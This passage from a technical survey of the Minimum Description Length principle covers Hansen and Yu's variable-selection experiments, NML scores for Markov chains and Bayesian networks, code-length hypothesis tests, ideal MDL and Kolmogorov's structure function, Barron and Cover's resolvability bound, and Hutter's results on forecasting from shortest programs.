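In *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length* (2001), Hansen and Yu tested how well MDL selects variables by comparing several criteria on simulated data, where the true coefficients are known. Each data set had 20 observations and eight predictors, with a correlation of 1/2 between neighbouring predictors, 1/4 between those two places apart, and so on. The noise was normal with a standard deviation of 4. They used three sets of true coefficients and generated 100 data sets for each.

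Their criterion gMDL uses a mixture code. The prior for the coefficients is a bell curve centred on zero, and its width is whatever makes the code shortest for the subset in question. For a subset of k predictors that explains at least a fraction k/n of the variation, the length in nats is

$$\text{gMDL} = \frac n2 \ln S + \frac k2 \ln F + \ln n, \qquad S = \frac{\text{RSS}}{n-k}, \qquad F = \frac{\sum_i y_i^2 - \text{RSS}}{k\,S}.$$

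RSS is the sum of squared errors, and F is the average variation explained per predictor, relative to the noise. The penalty per predictor is about ½ ln F instead of a fixed ½ ln n, so an extra predictor adds a larger penalty when the ones already in the model explain a lot.

A second criterion, iMDL, differs from gMDL in the shape of the prior. The table gives the median error of the fitted models, where error is the expected squared difference between the fitted and the true regression function.

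| Criterion | One strong effect | Three effects | Eight weak effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight predictors, no selection | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| AIC | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| BIC | 3.2 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| gMDL | 1.0 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| iMDL | 1.4 | 6.8 | 9.3 |

With one strong effect, gMDL selected exactly the right predictor in about 70 per cent of the data sets, BIC in 40 per cent and AIC in 20 per cent. With three effects, the criteria's results were much closer. With eight weak effects, every predictor belonged in the model, but gMDL kept only about three on average and so did worse than no selection. When Hansen and Yu raised the sample size to 50 without changing the signal-to-noise ratio, gMDL improved and came close to iMDL.

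These results favour penalties that adapt to the data, but they come from small samples in which the noise was normal and the true model was among the candidates. The interpretation of gMDL as a code length is also not fully strict, because Hansen and Yu fitted two settings of the prior to the data and added ½ ln n nats for each, while the theory they cite covers only settings fixed in advance.

Their example with real data concerns fruit flies. Geneticists had bred 66 lines of flies, recorded which of two variants each line carried at 19 locations on the chromosomes, and counted the flies' bristles. The locations, sex, and the interactions between sex and location gave 39 candidate terms for 132 observations. In an earlier analysis, Karl Broman found BIC's penalty too light to keep out spurious locations, so he multiplied it by 2, 2.5 or 3. All three multiples selected the same eight-term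 model. Without any tuning, gMDL and iMDL both selected that model too, while BIC chose nine terms and AIC thirteen.

On the scale where AIC's penalty is 2 per term, BIC's was 4.9 here and gMDL's was 7.4. The two-step code for names may explain why BIC's penalty was too light. Going from seven selected terms to eight out of 39 adds 2 bits to the name that identifies them. That is 2.8 on this scale, and adding it to BIC's 4.9 gives 7.7, close to gMDL's penalty. But nobody knows which locations affect the bristles, so the example shows only that gMDL agrees with a rule that a specialist had adjusted for the task.

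### The order of a Markov chain

In a Markov chain of order k for binary data, each of the $2^k$ possible recent histories has its own probability that the next symbol is 1. To choose the order, one splits the data by history, encodes each part with a universal code for the Bernoulli model, and picks the order with the shortest total code length. A higher order gives sharper forecasts but has more probabilities to learn.

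Hansen and Yu applied MDL to the Dow Jones share index from 1962 to 1988, recording for each of 6,429 days whether the return was higher than the previous day's. Listing the results directly takes 6,429 bits. Modeling them as flips of a coin with unknown bias takes 6,434 bits, because rises and falls in the return were almost equally common and estimating the bias saved nothing. A first-order Markov chain takes 6,181 bits, so the order of the days has a pattern that the proportions alone do not show.

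The result gives investors little reason for excitement. Even if returns were independent from day to day, a rise in the return would be followed by another only one time in three, because three of the six possible orderings of three returns begin with a rise and only one of those rises again. A shorter code is evidence of structure, but part of that structure comes from how Hansen and Yu constructed the series.

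The number of free probabilities becomes a problem for longer histories. DNA has four letters, so a chain of order three has 64 histories with three free probabilities each. Ralf Eggeling and colleagues used chains that merge histories with similar consequences, and chose which to merge by applying NML to each group of histories. Grünwald and Roos report that this method produced small models that predicted well on a wide range of data, while Bayesian scores for the same chains depended strongly on the settings of the prior.

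### The structure of a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of arrows between variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents", the variables with arrows into it. Choosing the arrows is a model selection problem in which the number of possible networks grows from 25 for three variables to about $4 \times 10^{18}$ for ten.

The factorized NML score of Tomi Silander and colleagues (2010) encodes the data one column at a time. It splits each column into groups of records with the same parent values and encodes each group with NML. For 100 records of a yes-or-no variable without parents, the complexity is 3.7 bits. With two yes-or-no parents whose four combinations occur equally often, there are four groups of 25 records, and the complexity is 4 × 2.8 = 11.2 bits. The two arrows are worth including if they shorten the rest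 of the column's description by more than 7.5 bits.

The total is a sum with one term per variable, so a search program that changes one arrow only has to recalculate one term. However, the score may differ between an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to X, even when both represent the same set of distributions. Silander and colleagues removed this flaw in 2018 by using a quotient of two NML probabilities, one for the variable together with its parents and one for the parents alone.

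The usual competitor is a Bayesian score called BDeu, which has one setting for the strength of the prior. In the experiments that Grünwald and Roos review, BDeu did poorly when this setting suited the data poorly, and the NML scores came close to BDeu with its best setting. Roos helped develop the NML scores, so he is not a neutral party, but the experiments cover both simulated and real data. Joe Suzuki found in 2016 that BDeu can also overfit severely when one variable in the sample is an exact function of others.

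### How many clusters?

Wallace and Boulton designed their 1968 message to choose the number of clusters. It describes the clusters first and then the measurements. Hansen and Yu applied a program from Wallace's group to 176 curves of the light that lemons, limes, oranges, bananas, cantaloupes and garlic reflect at different wavelengths. They first reduced each curve to 15 numbers by variable selection, where BIC and gMDL chose the same model.

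The shortest message had ten clusters for the six kinds of produce. Some clusters isolated bananas, lemons or limes, but cantaloupes vary so much in colour that they spread over a wide area. The program also assumed that measurements are uncorrelated within a cluster, so several round clusters can describe one long, slanting cloud of points more briefly than a single cluster can. The number of clusters in the shortest message therefore depends on the shapes the program allows, and may differ from the number of kinds in the world.

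### Formulas as models

Symbolic regression programs search for a formula that fits the data among all the expressions they can build from a set of symbols. Each model is encoded by its formula. The expression a·x + sin x consists of the six symbols +, ×, a, x, sin and x. If there are ten symbols to choose from, encoding the expression takes 6 log₂ 10 ≈ 19.9 bits, plus the bits for the value of a.

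Reuter and de Franca (2026), in *Are you sure?*, a review of how researchers in this field deal with uncertainty, describe a study by Deaglan Bartlett and colleagues. Instead of giving every symbol the same code length, the study used probabilities from a language model trained on established equations. Each symbol's probability depends on the symbols above it in the formula, so familiar combinations get shorter codes. MDL with a simpler code had already seemed to pick the true formula consistently, but the new code also removed accurate but implausible expressions such as $x^x$ from the top of the ranking.

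Reuter and de Franca point out that this code depends on the collection of equations and may prevent a search from finding reasonable formulas unlike those in the collection. The study also ranked only a limited list of expressions, which is much easier than searching all expressions.

### Calculating the complexity exactly

For continuous measurements, the NML complexity is an integral over all possible data sets. Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi (2024), in *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models*, note that with 100 points in the plane this integral has 200 dimensions. Researchers avoid it by integrating over the parameters instead:

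$$C = \int g(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Here g(θ) is the probability density of the maximum-likelihood estimate at θ when θ is the true parameter. For a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean, the estimate is the average of the data. Its density at the true mean is $\sqrt{n/2\pi}$, and integrating this over an interval of width B gives $B\sqrt{n/2\pi}$, the value used earlier.

For discrete data, the shortcut is easy to prove by grouping the data sets by their estimate, as we grouped coin sequences by their number of heads, and adding up the groups. This argument fails for continuous data because the data sets with any given estimate have zero volume, so the groups' volumes add up to zero. Suzuki and colleagues fixed this by using the coarea formula, a theorem from geometry, to measure each group by its area within the space of data sets. This was the first proof for continuous models,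 although people had used the shortcut for years. The proof justifies the earlier code lengths without changing them.

### Testing a hypothesis by code length

Many scientific questions involve only two models, a null hypothesis such as "the treatment has no effect" and an alternative. If the null hypothesis is a single distribution $P_0$, the difference in code length can be used as a test. By the no-hypercompression inequality, rejecting $P_0$ when the alternative's code is at least log(1/α) bits shorter than the code based on $P_0$ produces a false alarm with probability at most α. For α = 0.05, the required difference is 4.32 bits.

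This test is cautious. With 100 tosses of a coin, the NML code for an unknown bias saves 2.9 bits at 65 heads, 3.8 at 66 and 4.8 at 67, so it takes 67 heads to reject fairness. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects it at 61. A fair coin gives a result as extreme as 67 heads in only about 0.09 per cent of samples, far below the bound of 5 per cent.

In return, the researcher may decide to collect more data after seeing the first results. Suppose the first batch saves 3 bits, which is promising but not enough, and a second batch saves 2. The total of 5 bits passes the threshold and the guarantee still holds. To see why, write R for the ratio of the alternative's probability for a batch to that of $P_0$. Its expected value under $P_0$ is

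$$\sum_x P_0(x)\,\frac{\bar P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} = \sum_x \bar P_1(x) \le 1.$$

The same holds for the second batch whatever happened in the first, so the product of the two ratios also has an expected value of at most 1. A nonnegative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 exceeds $2^K$ with probability at most $2^{-K}$. Ordinary p-values lack this guarantee, so someone who checks after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 rejects a true null hypothesis about 14 per cent of the time.

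In practice, most null hypotheses are models containing many distributions. In a t-test, for example, the null hypothesis sets the mean to zero but leaves the variance unknown. The guarantee then has to hold for every distribution in the null model, and with the usual universal codes it generally does not. In 2019, Grünwald and colleagues showed that the guarantee does hold if, for a given code for the alternative, the null model is coded with the mixture of its distributions that is closest to the alternative's distribution in expected log loss. Harold Jeffreys' Bayesian t-test, which predates MDL by decades, already has this form.

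### Computing cost and the choice of luckiness function

The first practical difficulty is searching the possible subsets of predictors. Hansen and Yu consider an exhaustive search reasonable up to about 30 predictors. For larger problems the usual method adds or removes one predictor at a time, and it can miss the best subset. The complexity can also be hard to compute. In *Determining Principal Component Cardinality through the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, Tavory (2019) wanted to choose how many principal components (combined variables that summarise a larger table) to keep. He could not evaluate the NML integral, so he used upper and lower bounds on the code length.

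The choice of luckiness function or prior matters most when the competing models have nearly equal description lengths. Hansen and Yu compare two priors for the mean of 50 measurements with variance 1. A prior variance of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2.4 bits and a prior variance of 2 gives 3.3 bits, while BIC gives 2.8. A difference of one bit seldom matters for a single parameter, but such differences can add up in a model with a parameter for every row of a table.

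*Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (Giuffrida, Squartini and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of model for tables of 0s and 1s, which can represent networks or sets of time series. One kind fixes the number of 1s in each row exactly, and the other fixes it only on average. Both have one parameter per row, so a naive use of AIC or BIC would always select the exact kind, which fits at least as well. Measured by NML, the exact kind is also more complex.

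For a row of 100 entries with 60 1s, the exact model takes 6.7 bits for the count of 1s and 93.5 for their arrangement, a total of 100.1. The model of a coin with unknown bias takes 100.8. For a row of 100 1s, the exact model takes 6.7 bits and the coin model takes 3.7. In a table with 1,000 rows like the first, the exact model's description is almost 700 bits shorter.

For a single row, the exact model and the coin mixture with a uniform prior give codes of the same length. The 700 bits are therefore also the difference in length between two defensible codes for the same 1,000 coins. Giuffrida and colleagues conclude that the choice of prior hardly matters with one constraint on the whole table but becomes crucial when the number of constraints grows with the data.

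### What a single winner hides

The procedure returns one model even when several are almost equally good. In Hansen and Yu's fruit fly analysis, one criterion selected twelve terms, but its curve was so flat near the minimum that eleven terms did practically as well. They advise statisticians to examine several well-fitting models instead of only the best. Reuter and de Franca describe the same problem with formulas, since many often fit equally well and only further information can distinguish between them.

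Code lengths can also be used to measure the uncertainty among models. A length of L bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$, so a model whose total is one bit longer has half the weight. For the 60 heads in 100 tosses, the fair coin takes 100 bits and NML for the free bias takes 100.8, which gives weights of about 64 and 36 per cent. Hansen and Yu suggested in 2001 that Bayesian tools could assess the uncertainty among models in this way, and noted that nobody in the MDL literature had yet tried it.

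## 1991 to 2004: MDL restated with Kolmogorov complexity

Hansen and Yu suggested turning a code length of L bits into a weight of $2^{-L}$, which treats the code for models as a prior distribution. In 2000, Vitányi and Li used the same correspondence between code lengths and probabilities to derive MDL from Bayes' rule. They thought MDL's supporters usually presented it as justified in itself, on philosophical grounds. To justify it from first principles, they went back to the shortest programs, which Rissanen had given up in 1978.

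### From Bayes' rule to shortest programs

For data D and a hypothesis H with prior probability P(H), Bayes' rule is

$$P(H\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

Taking minus logarithms gives

$$-\log P(H\mid D) = -\log P(D\mid H) - \log P(H) + \log P(D).$$

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis minimises the sum of the other two. Both are code lengths, and their sum is the length of Rissanen's two-part code with L(H) taken from the prior. Wallace would have agreed with every step so far.

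These codes are the shortest on average, but they can be very long for individual strings. The code for a fair coin spends 10,000 bits on any sequence of 10,000 tosses, even one that consists only of heads. Vitányi and Li therefore replaced both lengths with the lengths of shortest programs. For the prior they took Solomonoff's idea and gave H the probability $2^{-K(H)}$. For the data they used K(D|H), the length of the shortest program that prints D when it receives H as free input. The rule becomes: choose the H that minimises

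$$K(D\mid H) + K(H),$$

and if several hypotheses tie, take the one with the smallest K(H). This is ideal MDL.

Replacing the prior term is easier to justify than replacing −log P(D|H). A researcher who does not know the prior may choose any prior, including the one this replacement implies, but H fixes P(D|H). For example, if H is a fair coin and D is 10,000 heads, −log P(D|H) is 10,000 bits, but a program of about 21 bits plus a constant can print D.

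A worse problem is that the formula always selects a trivial hypothesis. The hypothesis that D is some string or other needs almost no bits, and the shortest program that prints D with its help is just the shortest program for D, so the sum is K(D). No hypothesis has a smaller sum, because a program for H followed by a program that gets D from H is itself a program for D. Other hypotheses can at best tie, and the rule for ties favours the trivial one. In Vitányi and Li's example with n zeros, Bayes' rule prefers a biased coin to a fair one by about n bits, while ideal MDL rates the two coins practically equal. They concede that this seems wrong and ask under which conditions the replacement is allowed.

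### The Fundamental Inequality

Their answer uses Martin-Löf's notion of a random object. A string x is random relative to a distribution P if no program describes x in fewer bits than the code for P does, so K(x) is at least −log P(x). A program can also consist of a description of P followed by the codeword for x, so K(x) is at most −log P(x) + K(P), up to a constant. For a random x, the shortest program and the codeword therefore differ in length by at most about K(P).

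Applying this to the data and to the hypothesis gives what Vitányi and Li call the Fundamental Inequality:

$$K(D|H) + K(H) - \alpha \;\le\; -\log P(D|H) - \log P(H) \;\le\; K(D|H) + K(H).$$

Here α is the complexity of the distribution that H assigns to data plus the complexity of the prior. The inequality holds if D is random relative to H and H is random relative to the prior. If the prior is $2^{-K(H)}$, every hypothesis is random relative to it. The condition on D excludes the trivial hypothesis whenever the data have some regularity.

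Among hypotheses that meet both conditions, the one chosen by ideal MDL is at most $2^{\alpha}$ times less probable than the one chosen by Bayes' rule. Vitányi and Li call the two "roughly equal", which is fair only if α is small. An α of 20 bits allows a factor of about a million. Their α is larger than it needs to be, since a program that receives H can calculate the probabilities H gives to data, so that part of α can be a constant. With the prior $2^{-K(H)}$, the complexity of the prior also shrinks to a constant. But nobody knows how large these constants are, and they depend on the programming language.

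If a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row, the code for the fair coin takes 100 bits, while a program that prints the sequence takes about 12 bits plus a constant. For long enough runs, the data are therefore not random relative to their own source. If a researcher has examined the coin and gives the hypothesis that it has two heads a prior probability of $2^{-200}$, Bayes' rule still favours the fair coin by $2^{100}$ to 1, but ideal MDL chooses the two-headed coin. Vitányi and Li accept this result, and say that for ideal MDL there are only data and no true hypothesis.

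Such failures are rare when H is the source. If we count an outcome of length n as random even when the program is up to log n bits shorter than the codeword, the source produces a random outcome with probability above 1 − 1/n.

The condition on the hypothesis can fail too. Suppose there are $2^{1000}$ hypotheses, each named by a string of 1,000 bits, and a Bayesian considers them all equally probable. Her code length for each one is 1,000 bits, but a program of about 17 bits plus a constant can print the name that consists of 1,000 zeros. Ideal MDL therefore favors that hypothesis over most others by more than 900 bits, unless the constant is large, while she favors none. Vitányi and Li see this as some evidence that Bayesian inference is prone to overfitting and MDL is not. But the example compares two priors, because a Bayesian who adopts $2^{-K(H)}$ would favor the hypothesis by the same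 amount.

They also warn against listing only the data that a hypothesis gets wrong. If the data are correct English sentences, a grammar that allows every string of letters has no exceptions and takes almost no bits to describe, so this method would select it. This cannot happen when a description has to reproduce the sentences themselves, because that grammar does nothing to shorten them. Listing only the exceptions is safe when the inputs are fixed and only the answers need describing.

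### The simplest set in which the data are typical

Kolmogorov had proposed a way to exclude the trivial hypothesis at a conference in Tallinn in 1973. His only written account of it is an abstract of a few lines from 1974. He took a hypothesis to be a finite set S of strings that contains the data x. Given S, we can describe x by its position in a list of the members, which takes log|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. A two-part description, first of S and then of x given S, therefore takes K(S) + log|S| bits.

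One example is the string of 10,000 bits with exactly 2,000 1s and no other pattern. The table takes the string's length as given and omits each program's fixed instructions.

| Set containing the string | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 bits | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Strings with 2,000 1s | 13 | 7,213 | 7,226 |
| Strings with 2,000 1s and the same first half | 3,623 | 3,603 | 7,226 |
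| The string alone | 7,226 | 0 | 7,226 |

The trivial set of all strings loses here by 2,774 bits. Ideal MDL would not penalise it, because K(x|S) allows any program that prints x, including one that exploits the shortage of 1s. Kolmogorov's log|S| allows only a code that gives every member of S the same length, so any regularity that S leaves out makes the description longer. Practical MDL has the same effect because it encodes the data with −log P(D|H), so it is closer to Kolmogorov's proposal than to the formula of ideal MDL.

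The other three sets all reach the minimum, which is K(x). Kolmogorov's minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest set that does so, here the set of strings with 2,000 1s. The 13 bits that describe it capture the regularity in the string. The description of the set that also fixes the first half has 3,610 more bits, which encode noise, and the description of the set with one member encodes all the noise.

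For Grünwald's other two strings of 10,000 bits, the minimal sufficient statistic is either the largest possible set or the smallest. If the string records tosses of a fair coin, the set of all strings of that length already gives the shortest description, because the string has no regularity to describe. If the string repeats 0001, the simplest adequate set contains only the string itself, because all of it is regular.

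Vitányi and Li state that ideal MDL, Kolmogorov's statistic, and Bayes' rule with the universal prior all select the same set. Ideal MDL does so only if it is restricted to sets in which the data are typical; otherwise the set of all strings ties again.

Kolmogorov's structure function shows the whole trade-off. For every limit α on the complexity of the set, it gives the size of the smallest set allowed:

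$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log|S| : x\in S,\ K(S)\le\alpha\}.$$

For the string with 2,000 1s, the function starts at 10,000 and drops to 7,213 by the time α reaches 13. The function then falls by one bit for each extra bit of α until it reaches zero. Sets to the left of the drop underfit, and those further to the right overfit.

### What Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved

A set can be considered a good explanation of the data if it gives a short two-part description, or if the data look like a typical member of it. The randomness deficiency, log|S| − K(x|S), measures how far the data x are from being typical of the set S. Our string has a deficiency of about 2,774 bits in the set of all strings and almost none in the set of strings with 2,000 1s.

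Do the two criteria agree? One direction is easy. A program for S followed by a program that gets x from S is a program for x, so K(x) is at most K(S) + K(x|S), up to a constant. Rearranging gives

$$\log|S| - K(x\mid S) \;\le\; K(S) + \log|S| - K(x).$$

A set whose two-part description is nearly as short as K(x) therefore leaves almost no deficiency. It was unknown whether the criteria also agree when the complexity limit is so tight that every allowed description is much longer than K(x). Another set within the limit might have a longer description but fit x much better.

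Vereshchagin and Vitányi showed in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (2004) that, at every limit α on the set's complexity, the smallest deficiency any allowed set can achieve equals the shortest two-part length minus K(x), up to terms of order log n. The set with the shortest two-part description therefore also fits x best, to the same precision. A set that fits x best may not have the shortest description, because x can be a typical member of a needlessly complicated set.

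The theorem holds for each individual string. Most guarantees in statistics hold with high probability over data from an assumed source. Vereshchagin and Vitányi doubt the value of such guarantees for data like video, where the data that could occur in practice may have negligible total probability. Their result assumes no source, so it also applies when the true source is not among the candidates. Following Kolmogorov, they note that it extends from sets to probability distributions with a further loss of order log n.

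This loss matters a great deal for practical model selection. Rissanen's code adds ½ log n bits for each parameter, but the theorem ignores differences of up to some unspecified constant times log n. It therefore cannot settle whether a coin model needs a free bias parameter or a regression needs one more predictor.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi also proved that any non-increasing curve that starts at n or lower and settles at K(x) is, up to logarithmic terms, the curve of shortest two-part lengths for some string. Some strings are therefore typical only in very complex sets, so only a very complex hypothesis explains them well. A typical outcome of a simple source is never such a string, but someone who does not know the source cannot assume that a simple and adequate hypothesis exists.

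As with K itself, a computer can search for sets with shorter and shorter two-part descriptions and will eventually find the best, though there is no way to tell when it has. The deficiency is harder to compute, because no program can approach it steadily from above or below to any useful precision. We can therefore get closer to the best model without learning how good it is. Vereshchagin and Vitányi think this is enough, because people care more about finding the best model than about measuring its quality.

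### Barron and Cover's bound

A theorem about codes that people can actually use had appeared in 1991. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, considered a list of hypotheses, possibly infinite, with code lengths L(q) that satisfy the Kraft inequality. The two-part code selects a hypothesis from the list. To predict how good the selection will be when the data come from a distribution p, they defined the index of resolvability:

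$$R_n(p) = \min_q\left\{D(p\,\|\,q) + \frac{L(q)}{n}\right\}.$$

D(p‖q) is the relative entropy, the expected extra log loss per observation for someone who forecasts with q when p is the source. (The original paper misprinted the formula with D in the denominator, as Barron and Cover's *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"* (1991) explains.)

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.52, and the list gives the fair coin a name of 1 bit and the exact coin a name of 10 bits. At 1,000 tosses, the sum is 0.0012 + 0.001 = 0.0022 bits for the fair coin and 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 bits for the exact coin, so the index is 0.0022. The fair coin has the smaller sum until about 7,800 tosses. The hypothesis that attains the minimum is thus the most useful one at the current sample size, but it need not be the true one.

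If the observations are independent and come from the same source, and the index goes to zero as n grows, the selected distribution converges to p, even if p is not on the list. Barron and Cover also proved that the index bounds the speed of convergence, under a somewhat stricter condition on the code lengths than the Kraft inequality.

Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*, present a short proof by Jonathan Li in which this condition takes the form of a doubled penalty. Measure lengths in nats, so that the numbers $e^{-L(q)}$ add up to at most 1, and let $\hat q$ be the hypothesis that minimises −ln q(data) + 2L(q). Then, for every sample size,

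$$\mathbb{E}\,d(p,\hat q) \le \min_q\left\{D(p\,\|\,q) + \frac{2L(q)}{n}\right\}, \qquad d(p,q) = -2\ln A, \quad A=\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}.$$

The overlap A is 1 if p and q are the same distribution and smaller otherwise. For n independent observations the overlap is $A^n$. The proof has the same core as the guarantee for tests by code length, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1. For each q on the list, form the ratio

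$$r_q = \frac{\sqrt{q(x^n)/p(x^n)}}{A^n}.$$

Its expected value under p is 1, because the numerator averages to the overlap. The sum of $e^{-L(q)}r_q$ over the whole list therefore has an expected value of at most 1. The term for the selected hypothesis cannot exceed the sum, so the expected logarithm of that term is at most 0. Writing out the logarithm and multiplying by 2 gives

$$n\,\mathbb{E}\,d(p,\hat q) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(x^n)}{\hat q(x^n)} + 2L(\hat q)\right].$$

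Since $\hat q$ minimises the expression in brackets, we can replace it with any fixed q from the list without making the right side smaller. The expected value is then nD(p‖q) + 2L(q), and dividing by n completes the proof.

The criterion in the theorem differs from the two-part code because it doubles the penalty. With nine possible biases for a coin, naming one takes 3.2 bits, but the criterion adds 6.3. Barron and colleagues attribute the factor of 2 to measuring error by d, and other multipliers are possible.

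The choice of d also means that a small bound does not guarantee a small log loss in forecasting. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.01 and the selected hypothesis is that it never lands heads. The distance d is only 0.01, but the log loss is infinite as soon as a head appears. Barron and colleagues extend the bound to log loss, but only if the absolute value of the logarithm of p(x)/q(x) never exceeds some limit B, and the bound then grows by a factor of up to 2 + B.

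For models with finitely many parameters, the resolvability bound shrinks like (log n)/n. Brinda and Klusowski (2017), in *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties*, improved this to order 1/n. Their inequality also covers very small penalties and maximum likelihood with no penalty, to which the resolvability bound does not apply. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, had already sharpened some of the classical convergence results for MDL with a different method.

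### Shortest programs and practical codes

Barron and Cover's theorem gives the practical method more support than the results about shortest programs do, because it uses code lengths that a statistician can write down and has no hidden constants. But it applies to every code that satisfies its conditions, including poor ones. If the code used 1,000 bits instead of 10 to name the 0.52 coin, the index would favour the fair coin until about 865,000 tosses. Barron, Rissanen and Yu recommend calculating the index for plausible sources before seeing the data, to find out which code would work best. The theorem gives the penalty for a poor code, but the researcher has to judge which sources are plausible.

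Ideal MDL replaces the choice of code with a choice of programming language, because it measures code length by the shortest program. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, the NML code lengths for a fair coin and for a coin with a free bias differ by 0.8 bits, and changing the language could change program lengths by far more. So ideal MDL can't choose between models in just those cases where AIC, BIC and NML disagree. When the difference in code length is large enough to outweigh the effect of the language, AIC, BIC and NML usually agree too.

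Practical codes can also miss patterns that shortest programs capture. According to Barron, Rissanen and Yu, MDL differs from Kolmogorov's statistic in that its hypotheses are probability distributions instead of sets, and it looks for short descriptions relative to a given list of models instead of the shortest of all. If the list contains only coins and Markov chains, MDL will very probably treat the binary digits of π as tosses of a fair coin. The digits are not typical of that coin, so the theorems about typical data don't apply. Statisticians cannot in general test whether data are typical, because the test would require a lower bound on K(x), and no program can supply one for more than a limited range of strings.

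Vitányi and Li considered their findings consistent with the practical principle. They noted that Rissanen's stochastic complexity is the shortest code length for all but a negligible set of data and parameters, and that the exceptions are the non-random ones. This usefully explains why both methods work on typical data. They did not settle which code to use, and explicitly left that question to Rissanen, Wallace and others.

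Rissanen did not think that MDL needed such a justification. In their 1998 paper, Barron, Rissanen and Yu hold that the principle stands on its own, and that mathematical analysis can support it, expose abnormal behaviour and help to design good codes. They mainly take from the algorithmic theory a limit on all statistical inference, which is that no algorithm can find the best model of the data among all computable models.

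## 2003 to 2006: forecasting from the single best model or from a mixture

The two-part codes of Rissanen and Wallace select a single hypothesis, while Solomonoff's forecasts average over all hypotheses. In 1999 *The Computer Journal* published papers by all three in one issue. Solomonoff wrote about extrapolating ordered sequences and unordered collections of strings. Rissanen wrote about selecting and testing hypotheses, with a universal distribution to represent each model. Wallace and his colleague David Dowe wanted to explain the data with a message that states a general hypothesis and then the details. They thought Solomonoff's method suited prediction more than inference, because it gives weight to every explanation. But they expected that the most likely explanation would typically dominate the prediction as data accumulate.

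If they were right, forecasts from the single best model and from the mixture eventually agree. The remaining questions are how long that takes and how much a forecaster loses in the meantime by using a single model. Between 2003 and 2006, Hutter and Jan Poland, who worked at the research institute IDSIA near Lugano in Switzerland, answered both precisely for the case in which the true source is one of the candidates. Everything below assumes this.

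### Compression as a forecasting rule

Vitányi and Li had already given an optimistic answer for shortest programs. Write Km(x) for the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, whether or not the program ever halts. To forecast, consider every continuation y of some fixed length and choose the one that lengthens the shortest program least. For a true source P, they proved that

$$-\log P(y\mid x) = Km(xy) - Km(x)$$

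up to a constant. They concluded that compressing data is almost always the best strategy for prediction as well as for choosing a hypothesis.

The theorem assumes a computable source and a sequence that is Martin-Löf random relative to it. The source produces such a sequence with probability one, which is what "almost always" means. The result holds in the limit as the past x grows without end and the length of y stays fixed.

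The proof has two steps. On random sequences, the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture M converge to the true probabilities. Then Vitányi and Li replace −log M(x), which counts all programs that print x, with Km(x), which counts only the shortest. For this they need a result that Péter Gács published in 1983. If x has n symbols, then up to a constant

$$-\log M(x) \le Km(x) \le -\log M(x) + Km(n).$$

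For a string of a million symbols, the two lengths therefore differ by at most about 20 bits plus a constant. On random sequences, the case Vitányi and Li use, the difference stays below a constant. Levin had conjectured that this holds for all sequences. Gács disproved the conjecture by showing that for infinitely many strings the difference exceeds a function that grows without limit, although so slowly that nobody could write down a string long enough to make it large. Forecasts from shortest programs may therefore fail on sequences that are not random relative to their source, where the mixture's forecasts do not.

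The constant in the theorem causes more trouble in practice than these exceptional strings. If it is 10 bits, the score of each continuation can be off by 10 bits, so the ranking of two continuations is reliable only if one is at least a million times as probable as the other. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, replacing one head in a continuation with a tail makes it one-ninth as probable, so the theorem does not guarantee that an unbroken run of heads ranks above a continuation with six tails. Vitányi and Li advise making y long enough to outweigh the constant, but that is impossible when forecasting only the next symbol.

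### The shortest program alone

In *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, Hutter (2003) kept only the largest term of Solomonoff's sum, $m(x) = 2^{-Km(x)}$, and used $m(xa)/m(x)$ to forecast whether the symbol $a$ would follow the sequence $x$.

This method works when the sequence has no noise, at least for the symbol that actually comes next. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the whole infinite sequence. As the observed part grows, Km never falls and never exceeds 1,000. Because Km is a whole number, it can rise at most 1,000 times, and at every other step the forecast gives the correct symbol probability 1.

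But m is not a probability distribution, so the wrong symbol can also have a large value at the same step. Hutter proved that this value goes to zero for every computable sequence. In 2003 he left open how quickly, and *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) reported that it can be slow. Anyone who bases a decision on the forecast needs accurate values for both the right symbol and the wrong one.

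If the source is noisy, the forecasts may never converge to the true probabilities. Since Km is a whole number of bits, m(xa)/m(x) is always a power of 1/2. For a coin with heads probability 0.4, the closest values are 1/2 and 1/4. Rescaling the two forecasts to add up to 1 allows 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, which also miss 0.4. Hutter showed that for noisy sources, neither the forecasts nor the losses from acting on them converge in general to those of someone who knows the source. He did not suggest that this happens with sequences met in practice, and thought that mild extra assumptions might exclude it.

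Forecasts based on K(x), the length of the shortest halting program for x, are even worse. A halting program for n 1s has to encode n, and so does one for n 1s followed by a 0, so the shortest programs for the two strings differ in length by at most a constant. The forecast probability of a 0 therefore never falls below some fixed positive value, however long the run of 1s.

Hutter's results are consistent with the theorem of Vitányi and Li, because a forecast of 1/2 where the truth is 0.4 is well within what the theorem's constant allows, but they show that the constant matters. Researchers had often taken the closeness of two complexity measures as a sign that they forecast about equally well, and Hutter concluded that it is not.

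### Static, dynamic and hybrid MDL

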